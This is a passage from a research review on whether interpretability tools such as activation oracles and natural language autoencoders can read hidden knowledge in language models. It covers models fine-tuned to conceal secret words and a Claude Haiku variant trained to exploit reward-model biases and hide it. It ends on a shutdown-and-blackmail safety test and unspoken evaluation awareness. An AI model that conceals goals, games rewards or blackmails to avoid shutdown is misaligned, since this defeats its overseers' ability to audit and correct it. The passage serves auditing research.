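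It is also unclear how much better than chance these scores are. Guessing gets 10% if all ten answers are equally common, but if a quarter of the people share a favourite food, an explainer that always names that food gets 25%. With 40 people, a score of 25% is ten correct answers, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Patchscopes again had 32 attempts at each question, so its higher scores mean little.

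The probe is only weak evidence of whether the facts were in the activations at all. It was trained on 160 examples of 4,096 numbers each, so a low score could mean that the facts were absent or that the probe had too little data to find them. The target's knowledge of countries was poor even when asked directly, so no tool could have done well on that attribute. It knew the other five much better, but only in response to a sentence about the attribute in question. The model has to retrieve the sport to complete "Gravos Brixuna's favourite sport is", but it doesn't need to when it processes "My name is Gravos Brixuna". LIT may therefore have failed partly because the activations didn't contain the answers.

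Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer may need training on the same data as its target, which would make it much less useful for finding out what knowledge a target contains. Their shuffled and reverse tests establish only that an explainer can answer from its own knowledge instead of the target's, and that an auditor can't tell from the answer when this has happened.

### Secrets that activation oracles recovered

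Karvonen and colleagues obtained better results with activation oracles, even though none of the oracles had trained on a fine-tuned model.

They tested the oracles on their own reconstruction of the shuffled PersonaQA, with 100 people and the same "My name is" prompt. On the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained explainer and about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The untrained explainer is a weak baseline because an ordinary model has not practiced answering from activations. If ten of the 100 people like football, an oracle that has only learned to answer "football" gets 10% on that question. Running the oracle on the unmodified target would show how much of the score comes from such guesses.

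Their secret-word test is harder to pass by guessing. Each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B was fine-tuned to hint at one word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. The word never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The researchers demanded the word, the model revealed nothing, and they took activations from that exchange. They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Since there are thousands of possible words, guessing is unlikely to explain much of that.

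Other copies of Gemma had learned to treat the user as a man or as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a third task, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed a hidden instruction without revealing it, and the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. This task is weaker evidence because the prompt contains the instruction, encoded in base64. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but base64 is a standard encoding that any programmer can reverse.

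Black-box methods also extracted some of these secrets. The most successful had the model continue a text that began with words like "The secret is...". On one of the three tasks, such methods beat the oracle. By Li and colleagues' definition, those secrets weren't privileged, even if an oracle read them from the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether oracles can detect harmful tendencies. They fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and the original model's activations on the same prompt, which asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Subtracting removes most of what the prompt contributes, so if the oracle mentions finance, it is unlikely to have inferred this from the prompt. An agent based on GPT-5 then used the oracle's descriptions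 to work out what the model had learned.

With the oracle, the agent scored about 2 out of 5, roughly the same as with an earlier tool for comparing models and slightly better than with no interpretability tool. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but didn't identify the advice as harmful. Higher scores may have been impossible, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic. The oracle recovered the subject of the training, which is useful to an auditor, but the test doesn't show that it detected a malign tendency.

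*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) provides some independent evidence that the secret words are present in activations. It tests HARP, an agent that takes an activation and looks up the most similar entries in a stored collection, with no training for the task. HARP's average score was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for an activation oracle. A language model that guessed from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a fixed set of features, scored 0.51. The entries HARP retrieved clustered around the theme of the secret word, so that theme can be found in the activations without the oracle's memory or special training.

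### Why the two sets of results differ

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. On shuffled biographies, LIT averaged about 4% and the oracles for open models about 14%, so both missed most of the planted facts. Karvonen and colleagues used only the shuffled version, so they haven't overturned the score of zero on invented words. The secret-word and gender results are stronger, but Li and colleagues didn't run those tests.

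The training mix explains part of the gap. LIT was trained only on LatentQA's conversations about an assistant's instructions. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B on those conversations alone, it did badly on both biographies and secret words, and adding the other types of data helped a lot. They also compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each, one without the nearby-text task and one with 60% of its examples from that task. The oracle trained on the second set did better on most tests, so the benefit didn't come only from having more examples. The nearby-text task gives oracles practice in text inversion, which can't supply a planted fact, so practice in recovering text seems to improve an oracle's ability to read other things too.

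But the mix had little effect on some other models. For Claude Haiku 3.5, every mix gave about the same accuracy on the biographies. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku's higher score may be due to how the model learned the facts or how they trained its oracle, which differed from the others in several ways.

For some secrets, an oracle's success depends on which token positions its activations come from. An oracle for Gemma trained on the LatentQA conversations found the secret word in 4.4% of cases when it received activations from the whole prompt, and in 21.6% when it received only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Token positions don't explain the gap on the biographies, because both LIT and the oracles received activations from every token of the prompt. The choice of layers might explain it. Li and colleagues averaged LIT's scores over the first 15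 of Llama's 32 layers, while Karvonen and colleagues used the middle layer and found that oracles do much worse on classification tasks when the activations come from very early layers.

The targets also learned the biographies in different formats. Li and colleagues used plain text, while Karvonen and colleagues used chats in which the user gives a name and the assistant replies with a biography. A model trained on these chats has to start the biography as soon as it has read the name, which may lead it to retrieve more of the facts at that point. If so, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles had more information available in the activations. Even with this training, the targets' recall depended on the type of question. They answered over 80% of open questions about a person correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%. On Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better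 on the yes-or-no questions than the targets did.

The gender test has two possible answers, the favourite-sport question in the shuffled biographies has a few dozen at most, and the secret-word test has thousands. Torrielli and colleagues also found that choosing from a list is easier than writing the word. An accuracy figure for a planted fact is therefore hard to interpret without the same explainer's score on a target that never learned the fact.

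### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model that an auditor suspects of hiding something can make the oracle worse at finding the secret. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles with the same questions and method, varying only which copy supplied the activations.

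The effect was largest for targets that gave helpful hints and had learned only from the word game. An oracle trained on the unmodified model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a target with the same secret word. Counting near misses, such as a closely related word, raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. On targets that had learned to refuse all questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

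These averages include cases where the target was giving a hint. Anyone can guess "leaf" from a hint about something green that grows on a branch, so those cases don't require information beyond the text. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore also had targets produce controlled, uninformative text. The oracle trained on the unmodified model still recovered the words well from the targets that normally gave hints.

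The blind spots probably arise because an oracle trained on a model with the secret word "leaf" receives traces of leaves in activations from every kind of text. The training questions are about other things, so the traces never help it answer, and it learns to ignore them. The blind spot depends on the model the oracle was trained on rather than the model it examines. When a target model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, an oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on the moon model did the opposite.

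The oracle still seems to process the information missing from its answers. A linear probe on the oracle's activations identified the hidden word far more often than chance. When the researchers removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word rose again. The failing oracles were often confident in another answer, so an auditor couldn't detect the failure by looking for low confidence. These experiments cover one model and five words, and the effect may not extend to other kinds of secrets. Still, they show that the absence of something from an oracle's answers is poor evidence that the target doesn't represent it, particularly if the oracle was trained on that target.

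### A planted hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a much more elaborate secret. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to do whatever it believes reward models will score highly. Reward models are the systems that grade a model's replies during training. Other researchers had built this version in two stages. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

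An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of this behaviour, which meant establishing that the target knew its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the reply, which produced descriptions that mentioned something like "known reward model biases". Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without any of the target's training data, while agents with a sparse autoencoder did not reliably do so. Agents that could search all the training data also did better with an NLA, but those that could search only the pretraining documents did not, because they usually found the fictional study almost at once. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, and mainly helped them connect a habit with its cause.

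The text used to train the NLA contained none of the documents about the Oxford study. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialised the NLA from the fine-tuned target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. A description that mentions reward-model bias could therefore come from the activation or from the NLA's own weights, just as LIT could name an invented person's favourite food when the target had never learned it. The researchers acknowledge this implicit knowledge and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the model had learned.

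How much this matters depends on the auditor's claim. A description drawn from either the activations or the NLA's memory can support the claim that the target learned about reward-model biases at some point, because the NLA's memory is a copy of the target's. To claim that the target was using this knowledge when it added chocolate to a recipe, the auditor needs a description that comes from the activations. The comparison with the sparse autoencoder is also uneven, because the autoencoder doesn't start with a copy of the target's knowledge.

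Some evidence suggests that the descriptions draw on the activations. References to reward models appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where earlier work had located such a representation. NLAs trained on a later layer produced references to particular biases but not to reward models, which also matches the earlier work. If the descriptions came only from the NLA's memory, the layer and token should matter much less. A direct test would be to run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. Any mention of the Oxford study would then have to come from the NLA's weights.

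The layer results also show how much the success depended on prior knowledge. The researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the model because others had already found the relevant representation there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack that knowledge and could easily pick a layer at which the NLA never mentions the root cause.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted knowledge may be unusually easy to read because of the way researchers plant it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned to have false beliefs, harmful habits, secret words or, in one case, a love of cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web passages unrelated to the planted knowledge, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.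 Yet when they patched the average difference into a prompt, 20% to 80% of the most likely tokens were relevant to the planted knowledge. Adding the difference to the model's activations during a chat produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to work out what each model had learned. It identified the broad subject in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions, and in 82% without asking any. An agent without the activation differences identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

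Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. A model trained only on examples about baking can predict them better by representing baking all the time, whatever the input. To test this explanation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model. The fine-tuned model then predicted its training data worse. On ordinary text, two of the three models they tested predicted better, as expected if the trace came from overfitting.

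Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. Adding one unrelated example for every ten about the planted facts reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, so researchers have to balance realism against successful planting. Karvonen and colleagues accounted for this by using general chat for 90% of the data for their secret-word and gender models, and for half of the data for the models trained on harmful advice. Their successes on those tests are therefore harder to dismiss than the successes of oracles whose targets were trained only on a word game.

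A trace that stays the same across inputs is still internal information, but it is much easier to detect than what a model has inferred about a particular conversation. Suppose an explainer outputs "pharmacists" for the copy that learned to treat hospital workers as pharmacists. If it also outputs "pharmacists" when the user asks about the weather, it has detected the subject of the fine-tuning and may not be able to detect how the model has classified this user.

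Ordinary assistants learn from far more varied data than narrowly trained models do. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to models with broad chat training, they found little or no readable trace. Models trained for a somewhat wider domain had weaker traces than the narrow ones. An explainer that finds a planted secret may therefore have relied on a signal that an ordinary assistant lacks, even one that has a secret.

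## Whether good reconstruction shows that a description is faithful

An auditor of an ordinary assistant has no planted secret to check an explainer against, but can still test a natural language autoencoder by its reconstruction score, which requires no known answer. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an introduction to the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation, because nobody can directly check which thoughts the activation encodes.

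### The argument from reconstruction

If the reconstructor produces vectors close to the originals for thousands of different activations, the descriptions must vary with the activations. A verbalizer that wrote the same fluent paragraph about every message would score no better than zero. A question-answering explainer's correct answers don't show that those answers depend on the activations.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the descriptions are true, or that they go beyond the prompt. The reconstructor started as a copy of the target's lower layers, so given the words "hospital worker, night shift, can't sleep", it can compute a representation of a doctor if the target forms one. The description then scores well without mentioning the doctor. The reconstructor also learns any regular relation between descriptions and activations, even if the descriptions are inaccurate. If the verbalizer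 wrote "nurse" every time the target represented a doctor, the reconstructor could learn to reconstruct the doctor representation from "nurse", and the error wouldn't lower the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The descriptions also became more informative during full training on five tests with known answers, though on one the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86%. A model that read the full input would probably do well on all five, so the researchers use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower reconstruction score than the two for Haiku models but did best on four of the five tests. The targets differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by their reconstruction scores.

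The score can also improve while the descriptions become less useful within a single training run. After the sharp gains of the first 100 rounds, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs got worse at revealing how the target might have solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details which help little with reconstruction are replaced by others that help more, even if an auditor would have preferred the original details.

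### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and compare them with the text the target had processed. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. False claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

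The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since these were more often true. This advice is sensible for avoiding invented details, but it doesn't help distinguish the target's state from its input. A prompt's theme would be the easiest thing to recover from traces of the text, so it would also recur from token to token.

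*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model split each description into individual claims and looked for support for each in the source text. Another received only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

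| NLA for | Claims the text doesn't support or contradicts | Share of the description these claims take up | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 68% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 55% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 57% | 99% |

The descriptions were thus very informative and mostly unsupported. In one example, the source gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in turn. All three are wrong, but a reader can tell that the text is about to complete someone's real name.

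The judge saw only the source text, so these percentages include any claim the text didn't support, even a correct report of something the target had inferred. "The user is a doctor" would raise the confabulation rate even if the target did represent the hospital worker as a doctor. Most of the unsupported claims are probably inventions, like the performer's names, but the measure can't distinguish them from correct reports of the target's inferences, which are the kind of information an auditor most wants.

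Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The reconstruction score correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combines unsupported claims and writing defects. This doesn't show that better reconstruction requires confabulation, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, but it is evidence against the idea that more training would remove confabulation. The descriptions also became more specific to their texts. Lek and colleagues compared the right description with a description of a closely related text that had a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". By a few hundred training steps, the right description typically made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the other description did, up from 2 to 3 times at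 the start.

### Testing single claims with the reconstructor

A score for a whole description reveals little about any one claim in it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Deleting true claims about the text worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges faithfulness claim by claim, and measures how well a claim is grounded in the activation by how much reconstruction quality drops when the claim is removed.

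*Some observations about NLA explanations* describes a similar test with whole paragraphs, using the NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen description gave a consistently worse reconstruction than deleting it, so badly wrong text does lower the score. NLA descriptions of open models usually have three paragraphs, the last of which is about the final token. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing both of the others has little effect. Most of the score can therefore come from a statement about the word the target has just processed, which the auditor can see in the transcript. A claim in the earlier paragraphs about the user or the target's plans could be wrong with almost no effect on the score.

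### Arithmetic without written reasoning

In June 2026, researchers tested whether NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model does not write down. They gave about 900 school competition problems to three open models, Qwen2.5 (7B), Gemma 3 (27B) and Llama 3.3 (70B), and required an immediate answer. Each model's NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer. Since there was no written reasoning, any intermediate steps had to be in the activations.

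The researchers first asked whether the NLAs were accurate enough to distinguish such problems. They used the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − m‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and m is the average activation over the problems being compared, all rescaled to the same length. Perfect reconstruction gives 0. Ignoring the descriptions and always using m as the reconstruction gives 1, so an NLA with a value above 1 reconstructs activations less accurately than m does.

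For Qwen, the constant beat the NLA over the whole set of problems. The researchers then made variants of one problem, which asks how many cans of soup a dollar will buy, by changing the price of a can. On these variants, the constant beat all three NLAs.

This can happen even when the score on ordinary text is high, because the score depends on how much the activations vary. Suppose an NLA scores 0.75 on web pages. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 1, the average squared error is 0.25. The activations for different soup prices might have an average squared distance of only 0.05 from their own mean. With the same error, the FVU on these variants would be 0.25/0.05 = 5. From a score of 0.75, an auditor can therefore conclude that the descriptions distinguish a recipe from a legal contract, but not that they distinguish two conclusions about the same user.

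A value above 1 means that the score can't show whether a description is right about a detail as small as the price. The descriptions may still contain information about the price. Gemma's reconstructions varied with it in the right direction, while Qwen's showed no sign of doing so.

The same researchers also built an input-only baseline for reconstruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the problem and ten examples of NLA descriptions, and invented a description without access to any activation. A single invented description usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real one, but the best of ten could match it. Picking the best of ten uses the activation, but the choice conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Sonnet was also at a disadvantage because the reconstructor had trained on the verbalizer's writing. So any information the real descriptions conveyed about these activations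 beyond the problem text did little to improve their reconstruction score.

The content of the descriptions suggests the same conclusion. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, and Gemma and Llama each got 45 of them right.

| The description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
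| Singles it out from other numbers | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

A verbalizer that recovered the problem and worked on it independently would produce this pattern, because its own reasoning would lead to the right answer more easily than to the target's particular mistake. But a faithful verbalizer could also produce it. The activations came from about two-thirds of the way through each model, where a wrong answer may not have formed yet, and if the target was guessing, there was no reasoning to describe.

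One apparent success shows how hard it is to separate reading a model's activations from inferring from its input. Asked for the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers of which 561 is the smallest. This seems to explain the mistake, but Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same explanation from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Gemma itself mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts to invent a description from the same text.

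An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer evidence of answering from the input. Given activations from the problem text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions with the right answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong.

### Similar scores from very different descriptions

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, NLAs with similar reconstruction scores should make similarly accurate claims. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the texts that the verbalizer imitates in its warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many claims were true of the source text.

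| Texts imitated in the warm start | Final reconstruction score | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary notes on the text | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Notes in which Claude tried to make every statement false | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Only the last paragraph of Claude's notes | 0.67 | Not reported |
| The last 64 tokens of the text itself | 0.67 | Not reported |

Deliberately false notes barely lowered the final reconstruction score, although the resulting descriptions were true about a tenth as often. In the ordinary run, training lowered the share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%. These results come from a small model with a small training set. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more true claims, but its reconstruction score is only 0.61, so in that comparison too, the lower score goes with the more accurate descriptions.

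Although Claude was trying to make everything false, its notes almost always quoted the final word correctly, and that may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. The false statements may also have followed a pattern. If Claude's inventions about craft workshops differ consistently from those about music libraries, a reconstructor can learn to recognise the subject from the inventions.

The quote-only version bears directly on text inversion. Given the exact last 64 tokens, its reconstructor scored 0.81 before any reinforcement learning, higher than the ordinary NLA scored with its descriptions after full training. The verbalizer couldn't recover those tokens from a single activation, so the round trip at first scored only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, although the quotations were still inaccurate. The NLA had learned to write a different text on much the same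 subject. For example, from a text about a paleo diet, it invented a passage about a paleo cookbook that ended in "macaron", the source's actual last word. The researcher who ran this experiment regards it as quick and tentative.

Training does remove some falsehoods. In another version, every note ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, but stopped within the first 100 of roughly 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into each note, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 rounds. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help to tell them apart, and it takes up space in a description of limited length. Training for reconstruction therefore tends to remove text that carries no information, but a false claim can survive if it varies with the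 activation, because it then carries some information.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a general reason for results like these. A description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it, and it can do that without correctly stating what the activation does in the model. In their example, a description lists words that trigger the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the interpretation, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score.

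They compare this with a police line-up, where a witness's description of a suspect can be good enough to find the right person and still be wrong about what that person did. They also reinterpret the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. One would expect this if reconstruction depends on getting close to the right region of activation space, whereas if it depended on truth, both kinds of false claim should count the same. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

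The argument is sound for claims about an activation's role, but the line between identifying and describing is less sharp than the example suggests. "The target represents the user as a doctor" describes a state and also helps to identify it, if the activation is measurably different when the target represents the user as a nurse. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" in the description should then make the reconstruction worse. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the reconstruction, and object only that the score measures this effect and not whether the words are true. Carefully comparing rival descriptions could therefore support a claim about what an activation contains, if their reconstructions differ by more than the reconstructor's error. The comparison couldn't show that the target will use this content when it gives advice, which would require changing the state and observing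 the target's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the score as proof, and they support each case study with another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals or strategic deception, where auditors most want the tool. They propose that NLA reports put identifying and explanatory claims in separate fields, and mark explanations as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They also suggest reporting the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate for the uncheckable ones.

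### The length limit and paraphrase tests

Two features of NLAs might make the score better evidence than this. The first is the length limit, which keeps the verbalizer from quoting a long prompt in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed some verbatim quotation of the prompt, but it didn't dominate.

However, even a short quotation can allow fairly good reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of a text, with no description, and it scored 0.64. They built it to examine an NLA that receives activations from 12 neighbouring positions. That NLA scores about 0.8 and quotes an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Their ordinary NLA, which receives one activation, quotes 2.8. A limit of several hundred tokens leaves plenty of room to quote the text that matters most to reconstruction. The ordinary NLA probably quotes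 less because exact words are hard to recover from one activation, and better verbalizers may overcome that difficulty.

The other feature is that the descriptions still work when reworded. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which word choice or punctuation carries information that a human reader would miss. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score went up. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

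The reconstructor must therefore rely mainly on what the words mean. But a false claim remains false when it is paraphrased or translated into French, so these tests can't detect confabulation. Summarising the description in two or three sentences reduced the score substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both changes remove information. Contradictory claims can evidently be informative together, much as the three wrong names for Jonn Hart all indicate that a name is expected next. A method that rewards such lists of guesses doesn't select for descriptions that a reader can take literally.

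### Rewarding true claims

If training for reconstruction doesn't make descriptions accurate enough, developers can reward accuracy separately. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more rounds with an added reward from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude was given the text preceding the activation, along with four sampled continuations, and scored each description's accuracy from 1 to 9. The descriptions' claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and results on most other evaluations didn't get worse.

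Applying this reward throughout training worked less well, because the verbalizer learned to be vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean language programme's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's descriptions wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The description from the NLA trained with the reward throughout was of an academic event, "likely university setting", which is true but of little use. Bazzani and Mossing therefore apply the reward only at the end of training.

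Even the brief version rewards truthfulness only about the prompt. The judge couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so its instructions were to neither reward nor penalize them. An NLA could therefore become very accurate about the prompt while remaining as unreliable as before about the target. The error rate on checkable claims would then be a poor guide to the rest, and Šekrst and Geld's minimum estimate could be far too low. After this training, the NLA got clearly worse at only one thing, naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. A reward for agreeing with the text might well discourage reports of content that the text doesn't contain, though Bazzani and Mossing didn't test that explanation.

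Zhao and colleagues also reward agreement with the source text in their tool, which reconstructs a passage and then has a separate model answer questions about it. They applied it to one-sentence summaries of 250 patient notes. The tool invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while three explainers trained to answer questions directly did so in 87% to 99%. It also rarely gave the correct name (3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the explainers), so the improvement comes from leaving names out.

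The rewards don't seem to be responsible for the low rate of invented names, since the tool invented names in only 6% of cases before that stage of training. The division into two steps is a more likely cause, because a model that answers from a reconstructed passage can detect when the passage contains no name. The rewards did improve recovery of the patient's main complaint, from 38% to 51%, but during the same training accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, which is what the answering model achieves without a passage. All these measures concern fidelity to the input, so a tool that scored perfectly on them would be a perfect text inverter.

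Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task instead. They show that the usual score can fail to reward a true and informative description. When activations have length one, the lowest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve with description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that receive this description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" eliminates half the possibilities, but the average of two opposite directions is zero, so the error stays at 2, just as it would with no description. The verbalizer gains nothing by giving this information.

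Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose east. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, and unsupported claims increased less than under ordinary training. The method can still reward unsupported wording. Lek and colleagues considered correcting this with supervision from the source text, but note that it would bias descriptions away from information found only in the activations.

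## Changing the internal state or the prompt and watching the tool

Researchers can also change the target model's internal state or its prompt and see whether the tool's output changes too. These two methods differ in what a reader of the text could notice.

One test is to keep the text fixed and add a vector to the target's activations, so that the text no longer determines them. If adding a vector for "pharmacist" makes the explainer switch from "doctor" to "pharmacist" on the hospital message, the message can't have caused the switch.

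The other method is to edit the prompt so that the target should believe something different while its task stays the same. If the user adds "I've been mopping wards since ten", the target should stop treating the user as a doctor, although it still has to give advice about sleep. A faithful explainer's description should change, but so should the answer of any competent reader who sees only the message, so this method needs an input-only baseline. Its advantage is that an edited prompt puts the target in a state that ordinary text produces, whereas an added vector can push activations to values that no text would produce.

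If a tool detects a vector added to the target model's activations, it can't be relying on text alone, as long as the target wrote nothing while the vector was active. If the target wrote a reply during that time, the tool may have inferred the change from the reply.

### Injected concepts

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether their NLAs could name a concept that they had injected into Qwen3-8B. They used 58 concepts. For each one, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 64 pairs of contrasting passages, from which the researchers computed a vector. They left out xylophones because that vector didn't make Qwen3-8B talk about xylophones. They then ran the model on 48 web documents and changed the activation of every token at layer 12:

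h′ = h + α · m · v

Here v has length one, m is the median length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. In the main test α was 1, so the added vector was as long as a typical activation. The NLA described the resulting activations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each description was noticeably about the concept. Qwen3-8B wrote no reply, so a text-only reader would have had only the unchanged document to work from.

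The NLA's success depended on which layer supplied the activation. Although it had trained only on layer 24, it named the concept more reliably when given an activation from layer 12 or 18. An early layer also worked better than layer 24 for six models that had learned to keep a secret word, such as "snow", "moon" or "flag". Later layers may transform such information or add so much else that it takes up little of the description. A version of the NLA that received layers 8 to 35 together was more sensitive to injected concepts, which Bazzani and Mossing consider unsurprising because its input included the layer where they injected the concept. An auditor who reads one layer therefore can't treat a concept's absence from the description as evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

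Sensitivity to injected concepts kept improving for most of the NLA's training, unlike several other abilities that Bazzani and Mossing measured. This is good evidence that training for reconstruction teaches the verbalizer to use the activation. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer can report the target's conclusions, because the vectors came from passages about each concept and may resemble the traces that words leave in an activation. An NLA that only recovered traces of text would also mention the sea if someone injected traces of a passage about the sea.

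A related check in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate concepts fixed and swaps the activation, to see whether the tool ranks the candidates differently. A tool that answers from its own knowledge would fail this check. A text inverter could pass it if the swapped activations came from different texts. (Researchers also inject concepts to see whether the target model itself reports them, which the next section covers.)

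### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both designs to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. In one such test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to have it shut down and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

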